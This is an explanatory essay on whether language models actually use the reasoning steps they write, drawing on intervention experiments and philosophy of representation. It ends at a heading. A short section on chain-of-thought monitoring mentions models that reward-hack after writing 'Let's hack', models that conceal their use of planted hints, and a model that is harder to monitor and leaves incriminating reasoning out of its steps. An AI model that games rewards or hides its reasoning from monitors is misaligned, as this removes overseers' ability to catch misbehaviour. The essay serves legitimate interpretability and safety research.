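# When a written reasoning step counts as a representation the model uses

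## What a reasoning step is and what using it would mean

A large language model is a neural network that takes in text and produces a continuation. In 2022 researchers found that these models solve more logic and maths problems when the prompt gets them to write intermediate steps first. Since OpenAI released o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write these steps by default. The intermediate text for one question is the model's chain of thought, and a reasoning step is one sentence or line of it. For the question "What is 17 × 24?" a model might write "17 × 20 = 340", then "17 × 4 = 68", then "340 + 68 = 408", and then answer 408.

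A person who wrote those lines would normally have relied on them, working out 340, writing it down and coming back to it for the addition. The model may have done the same, or it may have reached 408 by some other route without relying on the three lines. In the first case, the step is a representation that the model uses. Explaining the difference between the two cases requires some knowledge of how the model produces text.

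### How the text carries a computation forward

Models work in tokens: words, fragments of words, digits, punctuation marks. One run of the network over all the text so far is a forward pass, and it yields a probability for each possible next token. The software picks a token by those probabilities, adds it to the end of the text and runs the network again. Levy, Elyoseph and colleagues (2025), in *State over Tokens*, write the loop as

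$$S_{k+1} = S_k \oplus M(S_k)$$

where $S_0$ is the user's question, $S_k$ is the text after $k$ more tokens, $M$ is the network together with the random choice of a token, and $\oplus$ means "attach at the end". $M$ takes in $S_k$ and nothing else.

Models keep some of their internal state between tokens, but this state adds nothing to what the text already determines, as Levy and colleagues note, because the network could rebuild all of it from the tokens. During a forward pass, the network computes activations, which are long lists of numbers, at every position in the text, one layer after another. Attention lets the computation at one position draw on activations at earlier positions. When the model is about to continue "340 + 68 =", the computation at the equals sign can draw on whatever the network computed at "340", at "68" and back at "17 × 24". The software stores the relevant activations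 in the KV cache so that the network doesn't have to recompute them. If the software deleted the cache and kept the text, the next token would have the same probabilities as before.

Information in the network moves only from lower layers to higher ones, even when attention carries it from one position to a later one. A result that first appears in the top layer can reach the bottom layer only by becoming a token, which the next pass takes as input. So in a network with $L$ layers, a computation that stays in the activations can be at most $L$ layers long, however much text there is, while each written token lets the computation continue through the layers again. Korbak, Balesni and colleagues (2025), in *Chain of Thought Monitorability*, conclude that any sufficiently long serial computation must pass through the written text, which then serves as the model's working memory.

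*State over Tokens* offers a comparison. Someone stands at a whiteboard with a problem on it, loses all memory every ten seconds, and may add one word to the board before each reset. This person would put up intermediate results, and would do a good deal in the head that never reaches the board. (The marks might even be in a private code, a possibility the paper takes seriously.)

The argument from layers shows only that some of the text must carry intermediate results on hard enough problems, not that any particular line does. 17 × 24 is also no longer a hard problem. In *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a test from September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra got 100% of 500 arithmetic problems and 97% of 1,205 grade-school word problems right when it had to answer immediately, with no written steps. A model like that could probably do without "17 × 20 = 340", while a weaker one might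 fail without it. Writing the line would then be what Korbak and colleagues call a propensity to think out loud in the stronger model and a necessity in the weaker one.

Newer designs may change how much computation fits into one pass. According to press reports in September 2026, Astra sends its activations through the same layers more than once, though OpenAI has not confirmed this. Raschka, who writes about model architectures and thinks the reports are probably right, explains that such a model computes more per token but still writes one token at a time with the earlier tokens as context. He also describes an experimental design from August 2026, the full-bandwidth transformer, which feeds the top-layer activations of one pass into the next along with the new token. In that design, the text would no longer be the only thing carrying information from one pass to the next.

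### Vehicle, content and misrepresentation

A representation is a part of a system that stands for something. Martínez (2025), in the encyclopedia survey *Mental Representation*, separates the vehicle, which is the item that carries the content, from the content, which is what the item stands for. On a hiking map, the vehicle is paper and ink, such as two short strokes across a blue line, and the content is that a footbridge crosses the river at that point. If a flood took the bridge away last spring, the ink is unchanged but the content is now false. A walker who trusts the map and ends up on a bank with no bridge has acted on a misrepresentation, and we can explain the walk only by citing that false content, not the make-up of the ink.

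Martínez holds that any theory of representation must, among other things, allow for this sort of error. This rules out the view that a representation stands for whatever caused it. On that view no representation could be false, because every odd cause would become part of its content.

Applying these terms to a model's text goes beyond the survey. On the most obvious reading, the vehicle is the string of tokens "17 × 20 = 340", though the activations behind it could also be the vehicle, and the content is that 17 times 20 is 340. Suppose the model instead writes "17 × 20 = 360", then "360 + 68 = 428", and answers 428. This closely resembles the case of the walker on the riverbank, because the content is false and the answer is wrong by exactly the 20 we would expect from that false content. If the model writes 360 and still answers 408, either nothing used the line or something corrected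 for the mistake.

Some steps give directions instead of making claims. "Let me check this another way" can't be true or false, but the rest of the text can comply with it or not. Martínez distinguishes indicative content, which informs, from imperative content, which directs. A shopping list is an everyday example of imperative content.

Written reasoning steps can mislead in a way that maps and brain states don't, because they are in English and arithmetic and so have a content for every reader, whether or not anything in the network uses it. Theorists of representation distinguish whether something is a representation from what it represents. For example, a forester can read a tree's age from its rings, but nothing in the tree does, so the rings represent nothing *to the tree*. The line about 340 could likewise represent nothing to the model, and its readable meaning can't settle whether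 it does.

### Four questions about one line

Much of the argument over chains of thought runs together questions that have separate answers. For the line "17 × 20 = 340" they are:

- Truth: is 17 times 20 in fact 340?
- Faithfulness: did the network reach its answer by way of that product, as the line suggests?
- Effect: would the answer have been different if the line had been missing or different?
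- Explanation by content: if the line does affect the answer, is that because it carries the value 340, or because of something else about it, such as the room it takes up?

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) calls a chain of thought faithful only if its reasoning is sound, the conclusion depends on it, and it leaves out no relevant cause. This definition includes both whether the reasoning is correct and whether it affects the answer. It is clearer to use "faithful" only for a chain that accurately reports how the model reached its answer, because the cases collected in the paper show that a chain can easily have one of these properties without the others.

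A step can be true without affecting the model's answer. In one reported case, a model explaining that √144 = 12 includes the line "144 = 12 × 12". The model still answers 12 when that line is deleted, presumably because it can also recall the square root directly.

A model can also write a false step and still reach the right answer. Suppose it is working out the perimeter of a right triangle with legs of 5 and 12, and writes that the hypotenuse is 16. A few lines later it uses the correct value, 13, without mentioning the correction, and gets a perimeter of 30. It would have got 33 if it had used the hypotenuse it first wrote down.

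True statements can make a false report. When researchers at Anthropic traced how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, they found features for adding "something near 36" to "something near 60" at work alongside others that calculate. The model's own description, when someone asked for one, was the schoolbook method of adding digits and carrying the one. That method does give 95, and as a piece of arithmetic there's nothing wrong with it. (The description came after the answer, so it isn't a reasoning step in the strict sense, but nothing prevents the same gap from opening in text that comes before.)

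Other steps do affect the answer but don't accurately show how the model reached it. Suppose the prompt for the triangle problem contains a planted false line, "5 cm + 12 cm + 13 cm = 32 cm". The model may copy the 32 into its last step and answer 32 without saying where the number came from. In experiments that planted answers as hints, Claude 3.7 Sonnet acknowledged the hint about 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 about 39%.

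A written step can contribute to a computation without describing it, even without any deception. *State over Tokens* gives the example of a program that lists the Catalan numbers, a sequence from counting problems in which each term is computed from all the earlier ones. After 1, 1, 2, 5, 14, the program computes 1·14 + 1·5 + 2·2 + 5·1 + 14·1 and writes 42. It uses every number on the list, but the list doesn't show how it got 42 because the multiplications and additions don't appear there.

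People most often skip the question of whether a step's content explains its effect. In the Astra test, the testers appended plain counting tokens (1, 2, 3 and so on) to the question and again allowed no reasoning steps. With 500 of these tokens, the model's score on competition maths rose by about 12 points from a baseline of 77%. On a different benchmark, ten of them lowered the score by about 14 points. The numbers have nothing to do with the problems, so their content doesn't explain these effects. The most likely explanation of the gain is that extra positions give the network more room to compute. The testers wrote this filler, not the model, but any real reasoning step also takes up positions, so some of its contribution could also come from the extra room to compute.

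### Ways to intervene on a step

Experimenters test what a step does by changing the reasoning and observing the result. They can delete "17 × 20 = 340" and let the model continue from what remains. They can edit it, for example to "17 × 20 = 350", and see whether the model answers 418. They can cut the reasoning off after that line and make the model answer immediately, which is called early exit. Or they can resample by removing the line, having the model continue from that point many times, and comparing the answers it reaches when it writes an equivalent line with those it reaches when it doesn't.

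In *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts*, Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg (2025) tested whether people can tell by reading which earlier steps a later step depends on. They gave a model the question and every step before the later one, then the same text with one earlier step removed. If what the model wrote next differed in meaning, they counted the later step as dependent on the removed one. At least one step had to separate the two, because a model that loses its most recent step can only write that step again. They used grade-school maths problems with DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3, always taking the most likely token to eliminate randomness. They then showed 80 people with university degrees 50 later steps, each with four earlier steps to choose from. People picked the right one 29% of the time, compared with the 25% expected from guessing.

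One item shows why the participants' task was hard. James runs three 60-metre sprints three times a week, and the target step is "Each sprint is 60 meters." The right answer was "Hmm, let me break this down step by step", rather than the more obvious line that restates the problem, including the 60 metres. Without the "Hmm" line, the model instead began its next step with "So first, maybe I should find".

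This is good evidence that readers can't predict which line influences the next one, but weaker evidence that they misjudge where the answer comes from. The models solved every one of these problems, and a change in the next line may only change the order in which a model presents its steps before reaching the same 540 metres.

### Why anyone needs to know

People already treat these steps as a way to interpret the model. Barez and colleagues estimated that 244 of 1,000 recent papers that build on chains of thought do this. Among the papers on autonomous systems, the figure was 17 of 27.

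AI developers also depend on the text. A chain-of-thought monitor is an automated system that reads a model's steps and flags suspicious ones. It can catch misbehavior because models that exploit a flaw in their training setup often write lines such as "Let's hack" before they do it. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) for GPT-6 Astra lists chain-of-thought monitoring among the company's internal protections, but reports that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor and less likely to put incriminating information in its steps. The problem extends beyond Astra. *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute, describes it as typical for one AI agent to check another's actions and reasoning text, and finds that several of the properties that make this possible are weakening. According to OpenAI's *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability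 across the model lifecycle?* (2026), part of the reason is that models that predict text better also reason better without writing anything down.

A monitor depends on the model acting on roughly the content that the monitor finds in the reasoning steps. It isn't enough for the steps to affect what the model does, because counting tokens do that too, and reading them wouldn't help the monitor predict anything.

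Researchers are far from agreeing on whether models use their written reasoning steps, though they are partly answering different questions. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, an essay of July 2026, cites a finding about effect, that 30% to 60% of the steps in some open models had minimal causal impact on the answer. In the same essay, Melanie Mitchell of the Santa Fe Institute addresses faithfulness, saying that the text need not match what happens inside the model. Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University calls the steps "mumblings" whose meaning may be incidental, a claim about content that could hold even if every step had a large effect. By contrast, OpenAI's Sébastien Bubeck holds that the model reasons as a human would.

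Philosophers of cognitive science have worked for decades on when a state inside a system counts as a representation, but few people have applied their answers to chains of thought. On the most permissive view, a step would only need to have a causal effect, so "340" would qualify if changing it changes the answer. On Nicholas Shea's theory, the step must also carry information about the problem, and that information must help to explain why the model gets such problems right. Ruth Millikan focuses on the consumer, the part of the system that takes the step in and acts on it, and holds that the step's meaning depends on what the consumer needs from it. Frances Egan treats content as a gloss that researchers put on a computation because it is useful to them, so there would be no further fact about what "340" means to the model. The counting tokens pass the causal test but carry no information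 about the problem, so they would be representations on the most permissive view but not on Shea's.

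## The view that causal effect on the answer is enough

On the simplest account of use, a model uses the line "17 × 20 = 340" if changing that line would change its answer. Programmers use a similar test to check whether a program uses a variable. They overwrite the variable and run the program again. If the output stays the same whatever value they put in, the program doesn't use the variable, even if it has a meaningful name.

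This view is appealing partly because nobody has to decide first what a reasoning step means. An experimenter needs two versions of the text and a way to compare the answers that follow, so people who disagree about the meaning can accept the same result.

The test also checks what is most in doubt, which is whether the model uses the step. In *Use and usability*, Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026) separate four conditions that people have in mind when they call an internal state a representation: the state carries information, the information bears on the system's goals, other parts of the system could process its format, and the system actually uses it. They explain actual use as a causal effect on downstream processes. A rat's brain could hold the location of the cheese in an easily readable format without this affecting where the rat goes. Their review is about internal states, but if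 we apply the four conditions to written steps, a correct line of plain arithmetic meets the first three almost automatically, and only the fourth needs an experiment.

Such experiments rely on a well-developed notion of causation. In *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025) adopt an interventionist account, on which explaining an outcome means finding what made a difference to it, well enough to answer "what if" questions and, at least in principle, to control it. This approach suits artificial networks unusually well because researchers can record and alter any part of them, which nobody can do with a brain.

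Geiger and colleagues themselves tie a state's content to its whole causal role, including what causes the state, so they don't treat an effect on the answer as enough. Harding's own criteria for language models, as described in *Representation in large language models* (2025), require that the activations carry information about something, that the system use that information to perform its task, and that misrepresentation be possible. The bare causal view keeps only the word "use" from this list, so its defenders have to show that the rest isn't needed.

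### The first tests

The standard experiments come from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* by Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023). Their model had 175 billion parameters and answered multiple-choice questions from eight collections after writing roughly four sentences of reasoning. The researchers cut the reasoning short after each sentence and asked for the answer. In other runs they put a mistake into one sentence and let the model continue, reworded the reasoning, or replaced all of it with dots.

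The reasoning changed the answer less than 10% of the time on three sets of school science questions, but more than 60% of the time on algebra word problems. Rewording it made little difference. The dots did not improve accuracy, unlike the counting tokens that helped GPT-6 Astra with competition maths three years later. Lanham and colleagues intended each test to rule out one way reasoning could be unfaithful, and said that none could prove it faithful.

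### The True-Thinking Score

These early tests gave results for whole sets of questions. In *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025) give each step its own True-Thinking Score.

To score a step, they make the model answer immediately after it by adding the words "The final result is". They then record the probability that the model assigns to the answer it reaches after its full chain of thought. They do this with the step intact or altered, and with its context (all the steps before it) intact or altered, which gives four conditions. They alter a step by shifting its numbers by 1, 2 or 3 in either direction, so "17 × 20 = 340" might become "17 × 21 = 338". If a step contains no numbers, they delete it, but in the context they only shift numbers.

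Let $S_x(c)$ be the recorded probability, with $x = 1$ for the original step and $x = 0$ for the altered one, and $c = 1$ for the original context and $c = 0$ for the altered one. The step then has two effects:

$$E_{\text{nec}} = S_1(1) - S_0(1), \qquad E_{\text{suf}} = S_1(0) - S_0(0)$$

The necessity effect, $E_{\text{nec}}$, is what the model loses when the step goes wrong and everything before it is intact. The sufficiency effect, $E_{\text{suf}}$, is what the step can contribute when everything before it has gone wrong. The score is half the sum of their absolute values:

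$$\text{TTS} = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(|E_{\text{nec}}| + |E_{\text{suf}}|\right)$$

Suppose a model has reached 408 in three lines and then writes a check, "17 × 25 − 17 = 425 − 17 = 408". With invented probabilities for the answer 408, the four conditions might come out like this:

| | Check as written | Check altered | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier lines as written | 0.95 | 0.93 | 0.02 |
| Earlier lines altered | 0.60 | 0.10 | 0.50 |

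The score is (0.02 + 0.50) / 2 = 0.26. The check matters little when the earlier lines are intact, because they already lead to 408, but it keeps 408 a plausible answer when those lines are wrong. An experimenter who altered only the check would have seen a difference of 0.02 and concluded that the step hardly mattered.

Taking absolute values means that a step counts just as much if it pushes the model away from its final answer as if it pushes the model towards it. Zhao and colleagues want to measure how strongly the model engages with a step, whether or not the step helps. But the score doesn't distinguish true steps from false ones, because it measures a step's effect on whatever answer the model gave. The false line "17 × 20 = 360" could score as high on the way to 428 as the true line does on the way to 408. If a representation must be capable of being wrong, as Martínez holds, a high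 score alone can't make a step a representation.

The test also has the model answer right after the step. A weak model that has written only "17 × 20 = 340" may give 408 almost no probability yet, whichever version of the line it has read. The step would then score close to zero, even if everything the model went on to write built on the 340. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that their method is "greedy" and may miss some causal paths. They also find that later steps score higher on average, as we would expect if the score misses influence that passes through further steps, though later steps may simply matter more.

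### Most steps score close to zero

Zhao and colleagues applied the score to eleven open-weight models, from 1.5 billion to about a trillion parameters. They used problems from GSM8K (grade-school word problems), MATH and AMC (competition problems), and AIME (a harder competition). They treat a step as decorative if it scores 0.005 or less, which means its two effects add up to no more than one percentage point.

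On MATH, nearly 60% of Qwen3.6-35B's steps were decorative by this standard. The share was about 35% for Kimi-K2.6, the largest model, and nearly 30% for Nemotron3-Super-120B, the lowest. These figures match the range of 30% to 60% in the Quanta essay. Larger models generally had fewer decorative steps, whereas Lanham and colleagues found that larger models relied less on their reasoning on most tasks. The two results are hard to compare, because a larger model could rely less on its reasoning as a whole and still write fewer decorative steps.

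The scores are also unevenly distributed. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems, the average score was about 0.03. Only 6.4% of steps scored above 0.3 and 2.3% above 0.7, so the invented check, at 0.26, would have ranked near the top. High and low scores alternate within a single chain of thought, so a reader can't skip to the part that matters.

Most of the decorative steps were intermediate calculations, not remarks such as "let me think". Some checks were decorative too. In one case, Nemotron3-Nano simplified a trigonometric expression to cot *x* and then verified the result by redoing the algebra. Altering the numbers in the verification changed the model's confidence in cot *x* by less than one part in a hundred billion, in either context.

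Zhao and colleagues found the same pattern when they changed words instead of numbers. For CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday questions, they had GPT-5 distort the wording of the steps, for example by turning "bookstores are designed to sell both books and periodicals" into the same claim about train stations. Most steps had low scores and a few had high ones.

A method that doesn't force an early answer also supports the finding. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) describes letting a model continue many times from each point in its reasoning and recording how often it reaches its original answer. A step is consequential if it changes that rate strongly enough or for long enough, so influence through later steps also counts. Consequential steps were still relatively rare. The remaining steps may still be used, since *Reasoning Models Know What's Important, and Encode It in Their Activations*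 (2026) attributes a similar lack of effects to redundancy, where other steps make up for the one that changed.

How often a step matters also depends on how hard the problem is for the model. In *From Decorative to Load-Bearing*, Jia and Mu (2026) took correct solutions by Gemma-2-9B, a small Google model, corrupted one step at a time, and let the model continue from there. The error carried through to the answer in 3.9% of cases on GSM8K and in 40.9% on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of difficult reasoning tasks. Only the GSM8K edits had changed numbers or operators, so they also tried each kind of edit on the other kind of problem. Changes of wording carried through in only 6.5% of cases on GSM8K, while changed numbers carried through in 64.5% on the multi-step arithmetic from BIG-Bench Hard. Difficulty accounted for nearly all of the variation they could explain.

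On the causal view, then, no sentence counts as used just because of its kind. A line of arithmetic can be essential for a model that struggles with a problem but have no effect on the answer of a model that solves it easily. I don't think this is a problem for the view, since a shopping list is also necessary only for some shoppers, but it does limit what we can conclude from the shares above. Some of the steps on MATH may be decorative because those problems are no longer hard for the models.

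### Removing steps and steering the model towards them

Steps that score low individually might serve as backups for one another, in which case removing many at once would lower accuracy. Zhao and colleagues tested this by ranking the steps of each chain by score, removing some, and having the model answer from the rest. With Nemotron3-Super-120B on MATH, accuracy changed little when they removed the lowest-scoring half, but fell quickly when they removed the highest-scoring steps instead.

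They then trained Nemotron3-Nano-30B on 300 of its own chains after removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps. Its accuracy on MATH stayed at 88%, while the average length of its reasoning fell by a third, from 732 tokens to 488. The paper gives the reduction as 66%, which may be the share that remained. On GSM8K, the length fell from 349 tokens to 279 and accuracy rose from 76% to 87%. These results show that the model can be at least as accurate with shorter reasoning, but they don't show that it made no use of the longer version. Zhao and colleagues make the same point about an earlier method of shortening chains.

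In their steering experiment, they looked for a sign of use inside the network. They averaged the activations at the end of steps that scored at least 0.9, did the same for steps that scored 0, and took the difference. They call this difference the TrueThinking direction, and they can add it to or subtract it from the activations at one layer while the model processes a step.

In the engagement test, the model starts out answering correctly despite an altered step. The experimenters add the direction at that step and count how often the answer becomes wrong, as it might if the model now took the altered step seriously. In the disengagement test, the altered step has misled the model, and they count how often subtracting the direction brings back the right answer. For comparison, they repeat both tests with a random direction of the same size. They derived the TrueThinking direction from AMC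 problems, and on MATH it changed the following percentages of answers:

| Model | Engagement: random | Engagement: TrueThinking | Disengagement: random | Disengagement: TrueThinking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen-2.5 | 2.0 | 49.8 | 30.2 | 69.2 |
| Llama-3.1 | 5.0 | 14.0 | 47.9 | 54.2 |
| Nemotron | 21.5 | 59.5 | 44.6 | 56.3 |

Each figure is for the layer where that direction worked best. The Qwen results are strong in both tests. For the other two models, a random direction did nearly as well at disengagement, so almost any disturbance of a misleading step seems able to correct the answer. The engagement results are more convincing, but any wrong answer counted as a success, including answers unrelated to the altered numbers.

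Zhao and colleagues ran another test whose result is harder to explain as disturbance. They took cases in which the earlier steps were wrong, a decorative check was right, and the model followed the earlier steps to a wrong answer. Adding the direction at the check recovered the right answer in about 51% of these cases at the best layer. Merely disturbing the check, which held the only correct lines, shouldn't lead the model to the right answer. If the finding holds up, the text alone doesn't determine whether a model uses a step, because the same words can start to affect the answer when the activations change.

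### Dretske's soprano

All these experiments measure how much a step affects the answer, but a step could affect the answer for reasons unrelated to what it says. The philosopher Fred Dretske gave the classic example in 1988, in which a soprano sings a high note and shatters a glass. Her words may be a plea for mercy, but the glass would still break if they were nonsense syllables. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Mental Causation* explains that the sound's acoustic properties break the glass and its semantic properties play no causal role in this effect.

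The example is a serious problem for anyone who takes a reasoning step's effect on the answer as proof that the model uses the step as a representation. Deleting "17 × 20 = 340" removes a product, but it also removes several token positions and a familiar pattern of digits and symbols. The answer might change because of any of these. The counting tokens that helped Astra are a real case of the same kind.

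Defenders of the causal view have a good reply when the step contains a number. Changing 340 to 342 alters what the line says but keeps the wording, and almost always the length, the same. Zhao and colleagues give this as their reason for using such small shifts. If the answer changes too, what the line says must have had something to do with it, because extra room to compute can't explain a difference between two versions of the same length.

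A sceptic can answer that the edit has changed the digits as well as the value. The encyclopedia discusses this worry about "what if" tests in a general form: removing one property may also remove another, and the second may be the one that causes the effect. It borrows another example from Dretske, a vending machine that accepts a quarter because of its size, weight and so on. Being a real quarter depends on having come from a US mint, but the machine can't respond to that, so it would also accept a good counterfeit. A network likewise takes in tokens, and it is hard to see how it could respond to what they mean beyond responding to which tokens they are.

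Not everyone accepts that this leaves meaning with no causal role. In *The Causal Relevance of Content to Computation*, Rescorla uses an interventionist theory to defend a causal role for content, and rejects the view that computation merely manipulates symbols by their form. For reasoning steps, an experimenter could make some progress on this question by also running the opposite test, which changes the tokens but keeps the content, as in "twenty seventeens make 340". If the answer stays the same when the step is reworded but changes when the value changes, the step's content explains the pattern better than its exact tokens do. Lanham and colleagues' rewording test points toward content for whole chains, but the True-Thinking Score includes no such comparison for single steps.

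The reply also doesn't apply to steps without numbers. Zhao and colleagues delete those steps in their maths experiments, which removes their content, their wording and the room they provide for computation all at once. A high score for "Wait, maybe I misread the problem" therefore doesn't show that the step's content affected the answer, so the soprano objection still stands.

Even a small numerical edit can make the reasoning incoherent as well as change a value. "17 × 21 = 338" is false and may contradict the lines around it. In the trigonometric check, shifting the numbers changed the exponents and turned a sound derivation into nonsense. The probability of the original answer might fall because the text no longer makes sense, even if the model didn't use the new value. The score can't distinguish this from a case where the model did use the new value, because it tracks only the probability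 of the original answer. If the probability of 408 drops from 0.95 to 0.40, the lost probability may have moved to 406, as the altered line implies (338 + 68), or spread over dozens of numbers.

In one of Lanham and colleagues' examples, editing a reasoning step changed the model's answer, but the content of the edited step doesn't explain the model's final choice. The question was what percentage of an invented people, the Huhulians, own at least four TVs, given that 30% own a TV and 24% of those own at least four. The right answer is 7.2%. After the researchers changed the 24% to 20% in the reasoning, the model worked out 6%, which follows from the edit but wasn't among the options. It then chose 4.67%, although 7.2% was closer to 6%.

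Bhupatiraju and Nyaupane (2026) conclude in *Are Stated Reasoning Steps Causally Load-Bearing?* that a drop in performance shows that the reasoning tokens matter, but can't show that a particular step carries its content into the answer. To show that, they use edits for which they can predict the new answer. Jia and Mu have weaker evidence of the same kind. The model's continuation repeated more of the words and numbers introduced by the edit when the error carried through to the answer than when the model ignored the error. So at least some of the effect seems to come from what the altered step says.

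For numerical steps with high scores, content is the most natural explanation of the effect, though the score alone doesn't establish it. Dretske would have wanted more evidence than even a perfect edit provides. *Dretske and the causality of reasons* sets out his distinction between a triggering cause, which sets off a piece of behaviour, and a structuring cause, which explains why that trigger has that result. A fall in temperature triggers a thermostat to switch on the furnace, and the structuring cause explains why the thermostat's internal state controls the furnace. Dretske held that explanations by reasons are always about structuring causes. When we edit 340 to 342 and get 410, we learn about the trigger. To explain why digits after an equals sign affect a model's answer in this way, we have to look at its training, and presumably part of the explanation is that such digits were usually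 correct.

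## The view that a step must carry information that explains success

Dretske based a theory of content on how animals learn by reward. Suppose a light comes on whenever there is a peanut on the right, and an animal learns to reach right when it sees the light. Some state inside the animal now correlates with the light, with activity in its eyes and with the position of the peanut. Only the correlation with the peanut explains why reaching right was worth repeating. So on Dretske's theory, as Shea explains in *Representation in Cognitive Science* (2018), the state's content is that there is a peanut on the right.

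Shea generalises this idea. In his account, evolution and survival can have the role that reward has in Dretske's theory. The useful correlation can develop while the system learns to act on it, as Shea thinks happens when someone trains an artificial neural network, so it needn't exist before learning starts. Several states, each with its own content, can also work together.

Shea doesn't discuss chains of thought, so we have to extend his theory to ask whether the information in "17 × 20 = 340" helps explain the model's success.

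### What the model has to succeed at

Success is relative to what Shea calls a task function, an outcome that meets two conditions. The system must produce it robustly, which means in response to different inputs and in a range of external circumstances. The outcome must also have a suitable history: natural selection favoured it, learning from feedback reinforced it, or it helped an organism to survive. (Deliberate design counts too, but Shea sets it aside when explaining where content first comes from, because a designer's intentions already have content.)

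Shea's main illustration is a small machine that runs along a line to a charger. One internal register, *r*, tracks the machine's position and another, *t*, tracks the charger's. Subtracting *r* from *t* gives the distance left to travel, which sets the speed of the wheels. The value of *t* changes at random until the machine happens to reach a charger, and then stays fixed. The machine can now get to the charger from anywhere on the line, even if someone pushes it off course, so reaching the charger has become a task function.

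When a language model answers 408, its task could be to multiply correctly or to write what people would probably write. Williams (2025), in *Can structural correspondences ground real world representational content in Large Language Models?*, uses Shea's theory to decide between such descriptions. Pre-training adjusts the network according to how well it predicts the next token of existing text, so if a mistake is more common in that text than the truth, pre-training reinforces the mistake. But in later training on human feedback, raters favour answers that are true and helpful, so the truth of an answer is part of why the model comes to give such answers.

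To illustrate the difference, Williams imagines that Poland has moved its capital to Kraków and hardly anyone has heard. A model that still answers "Warsaw" succeeds if its task is to predict text but fails if its task is to answer correctly.

Developers usually train reasoning models further by rewarding final answers that match a known solution, a stage Williams doesn't cover. By the same argument, this stage should give a model the task function of solving such problems correctly, since a wrong answer isn't rewarded however common it is.

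That reward typically depends only on the final answer, so it doesn't directly favour writing 340 along the way. The model may have kept the habit of writing correct partial products because it led to correct answers, which would fit Shea's theory well. But the model could also have picked up the habit from human solutions in pre-training and kept it because nothing discouraged it. In that case, the 340 wouldn't help explain why the model is good at multiplication.

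### Why one problem isn't enough

One thing carries correlational information about another if its state changes the probability of the other's state. For a system to be able to exploit the correlation, it must hold throughout some region for a single underlying reason:

$$P(Gb \mid Fa) > P(Gb)$$

Here $Fa$ means item $a$ is in state $F$, and $Gb$ means item $b$ is in state $G$. A correlation that consistently lowers the probability also counts. To show why the single reason matters, Shea imagines someone who falls ill after eating meat of a certain green colour and then avoids leaves of that colour too. If the leaves happen to be poisonous for an unrelated reason, the person is right about them only by luck.

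The definition doesn't help with a single multiplication. The product of 17 and 20 is necessarily 340, so the probability of that result is already 1 and no line of text can raise it. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, makes a related point about activations. One activation by itself is like a variable that never changes, so the question of how much information it carries has a trivial answer. The information is in the pattern of activations over many inputs.

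The same is true of written steps. The number that the model writes after its first multiplication varies from problem to problem, and so does the correct partial product. If the model is usually right, the correct partial product is much more likely to be 340 in a problem where the model has written 340 than in a problem picked at random. Shea's definition covers such systematic relations, including for values that have never come up before. Someone who has learned from a few stumps that the number of rings matches a tree's age in years can date a tree with 42 rings without having seen one like it. Similarly, a written step could carry information about a product that the model has never written before.

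A step may carry the information only for a small range of inputs. A model might write informative partial products when multiplying two-digit numbers but near-random ones for ten-digit numbers, so the same wording would carry the information only in the two-digit case.

### Which correlation gives the content

A line that correlates with one thing correlates with many others, so Shea needs a way to choose among them. The standard example is the frog that snaps at flies. Certain cells in its eye fire when a little black thing passes, and little black things are usually nutritious flying objects. If we explain the evolution of the snapping by the cells' correlation with little black things, we have to add that such things are usually food. The correlation with nutritious flying objects explains it without that extra link, so Shea calls its role in the explanation unmediated.

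Shea uses *unmediated explanatory information* for the exploitable correlational information in a system's components that plays this direct role in explaining how the system performs its task functions. The information must explain that performance through the algorithm the components carry out. The explanation can concern how the outcome became established or how the system produces it in varied circumstances. For Shea, carrying unmediated explanatory information about a condition is sufficient for a component to represent that condition, but not necessary, so a step that carries no such information could still be a representation on other grounds.

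The number 340 in the model's first line correlates with both the partial product and what people usually write after "17 × 20 =". What people usually write helps the model get 408 only because people are usually right about such products, so it resembles the little black things. The partial product explains the success directly, because adding it to 68 gives 408.

Unlike Egan, Shea regards these explanatory relations as objective. His theory also does not need the consumer that Millikan's theory requires, because the content comes from how all the components together perform the task.

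### A test with invented numbers

Shea offers a rough test for this kind of information. We consider how performance would change if each candidate correlation were stronger or weaker. The best candidate is the one that would most improve performance if strengthened and most damage it if weakened.

Suppose a small model attempts 1,000 multiplication problems, each time writing two partial products and adding them. Its first partial product is right in 900 of them. The final answer is right 95% of the time when that product is right and 5% of the time when it is wrong, so the model gets 0.90 × 0.95 + 0.10 × 0.05 = 86% of the answers right.

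We want to know whether the first line represents the true partial product or the number that people most often write for it. These are the same in 960 problems. In the other 40, people tend to make a particular slip, such as dropping a zero, and the model writes the common slip in 30 of them and the true product in 10. If the rates of 95% and 5% still hold after experimenters edit the line, the results are:

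| Edit to the first line | Lines with the true product | Answers right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 900 | 86.0% |
| Always give the true product | 1,000 | 95.0% |
| Always give the number people usually write | 960 | 91.4% |
| Replace the 30 common slips with other wrong numbers | 900 | 86.0% |
| Replace 200 of the true products with wrong numbers | 700 | 68.0% |

On balance, the test favours the true product. Strengthening the correlation with the true product raises accuracy by 9 points, compared with 5.4 for the usual number. Replacing the common slips weakens only the correlation with the usual number, and it doesn't lower accuracy. The large drop in the last row shows that the line matters, but it doesn't separate the two candidates, because a wrong number in most problems breaks both correlations.

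It wouldn't necessarily do so for a model with only pre-training. If success means writing what people would write, a common slip that leads to a common wrong answer is a success, and the 40 problems would count the other way.

Shea treats the test as fallible evidence, not as part of the definition. If the model has a backup, such as recalling 408 directly, weakening a correlation may not reduce its success even though the line carries the relevant information. Ideally, the test also applies to the circumstances in which the behaviour became established. A model may have depended on its partial products only early in training, so experimenters would learn more by also testing copies saved then.

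### Harding's criteria

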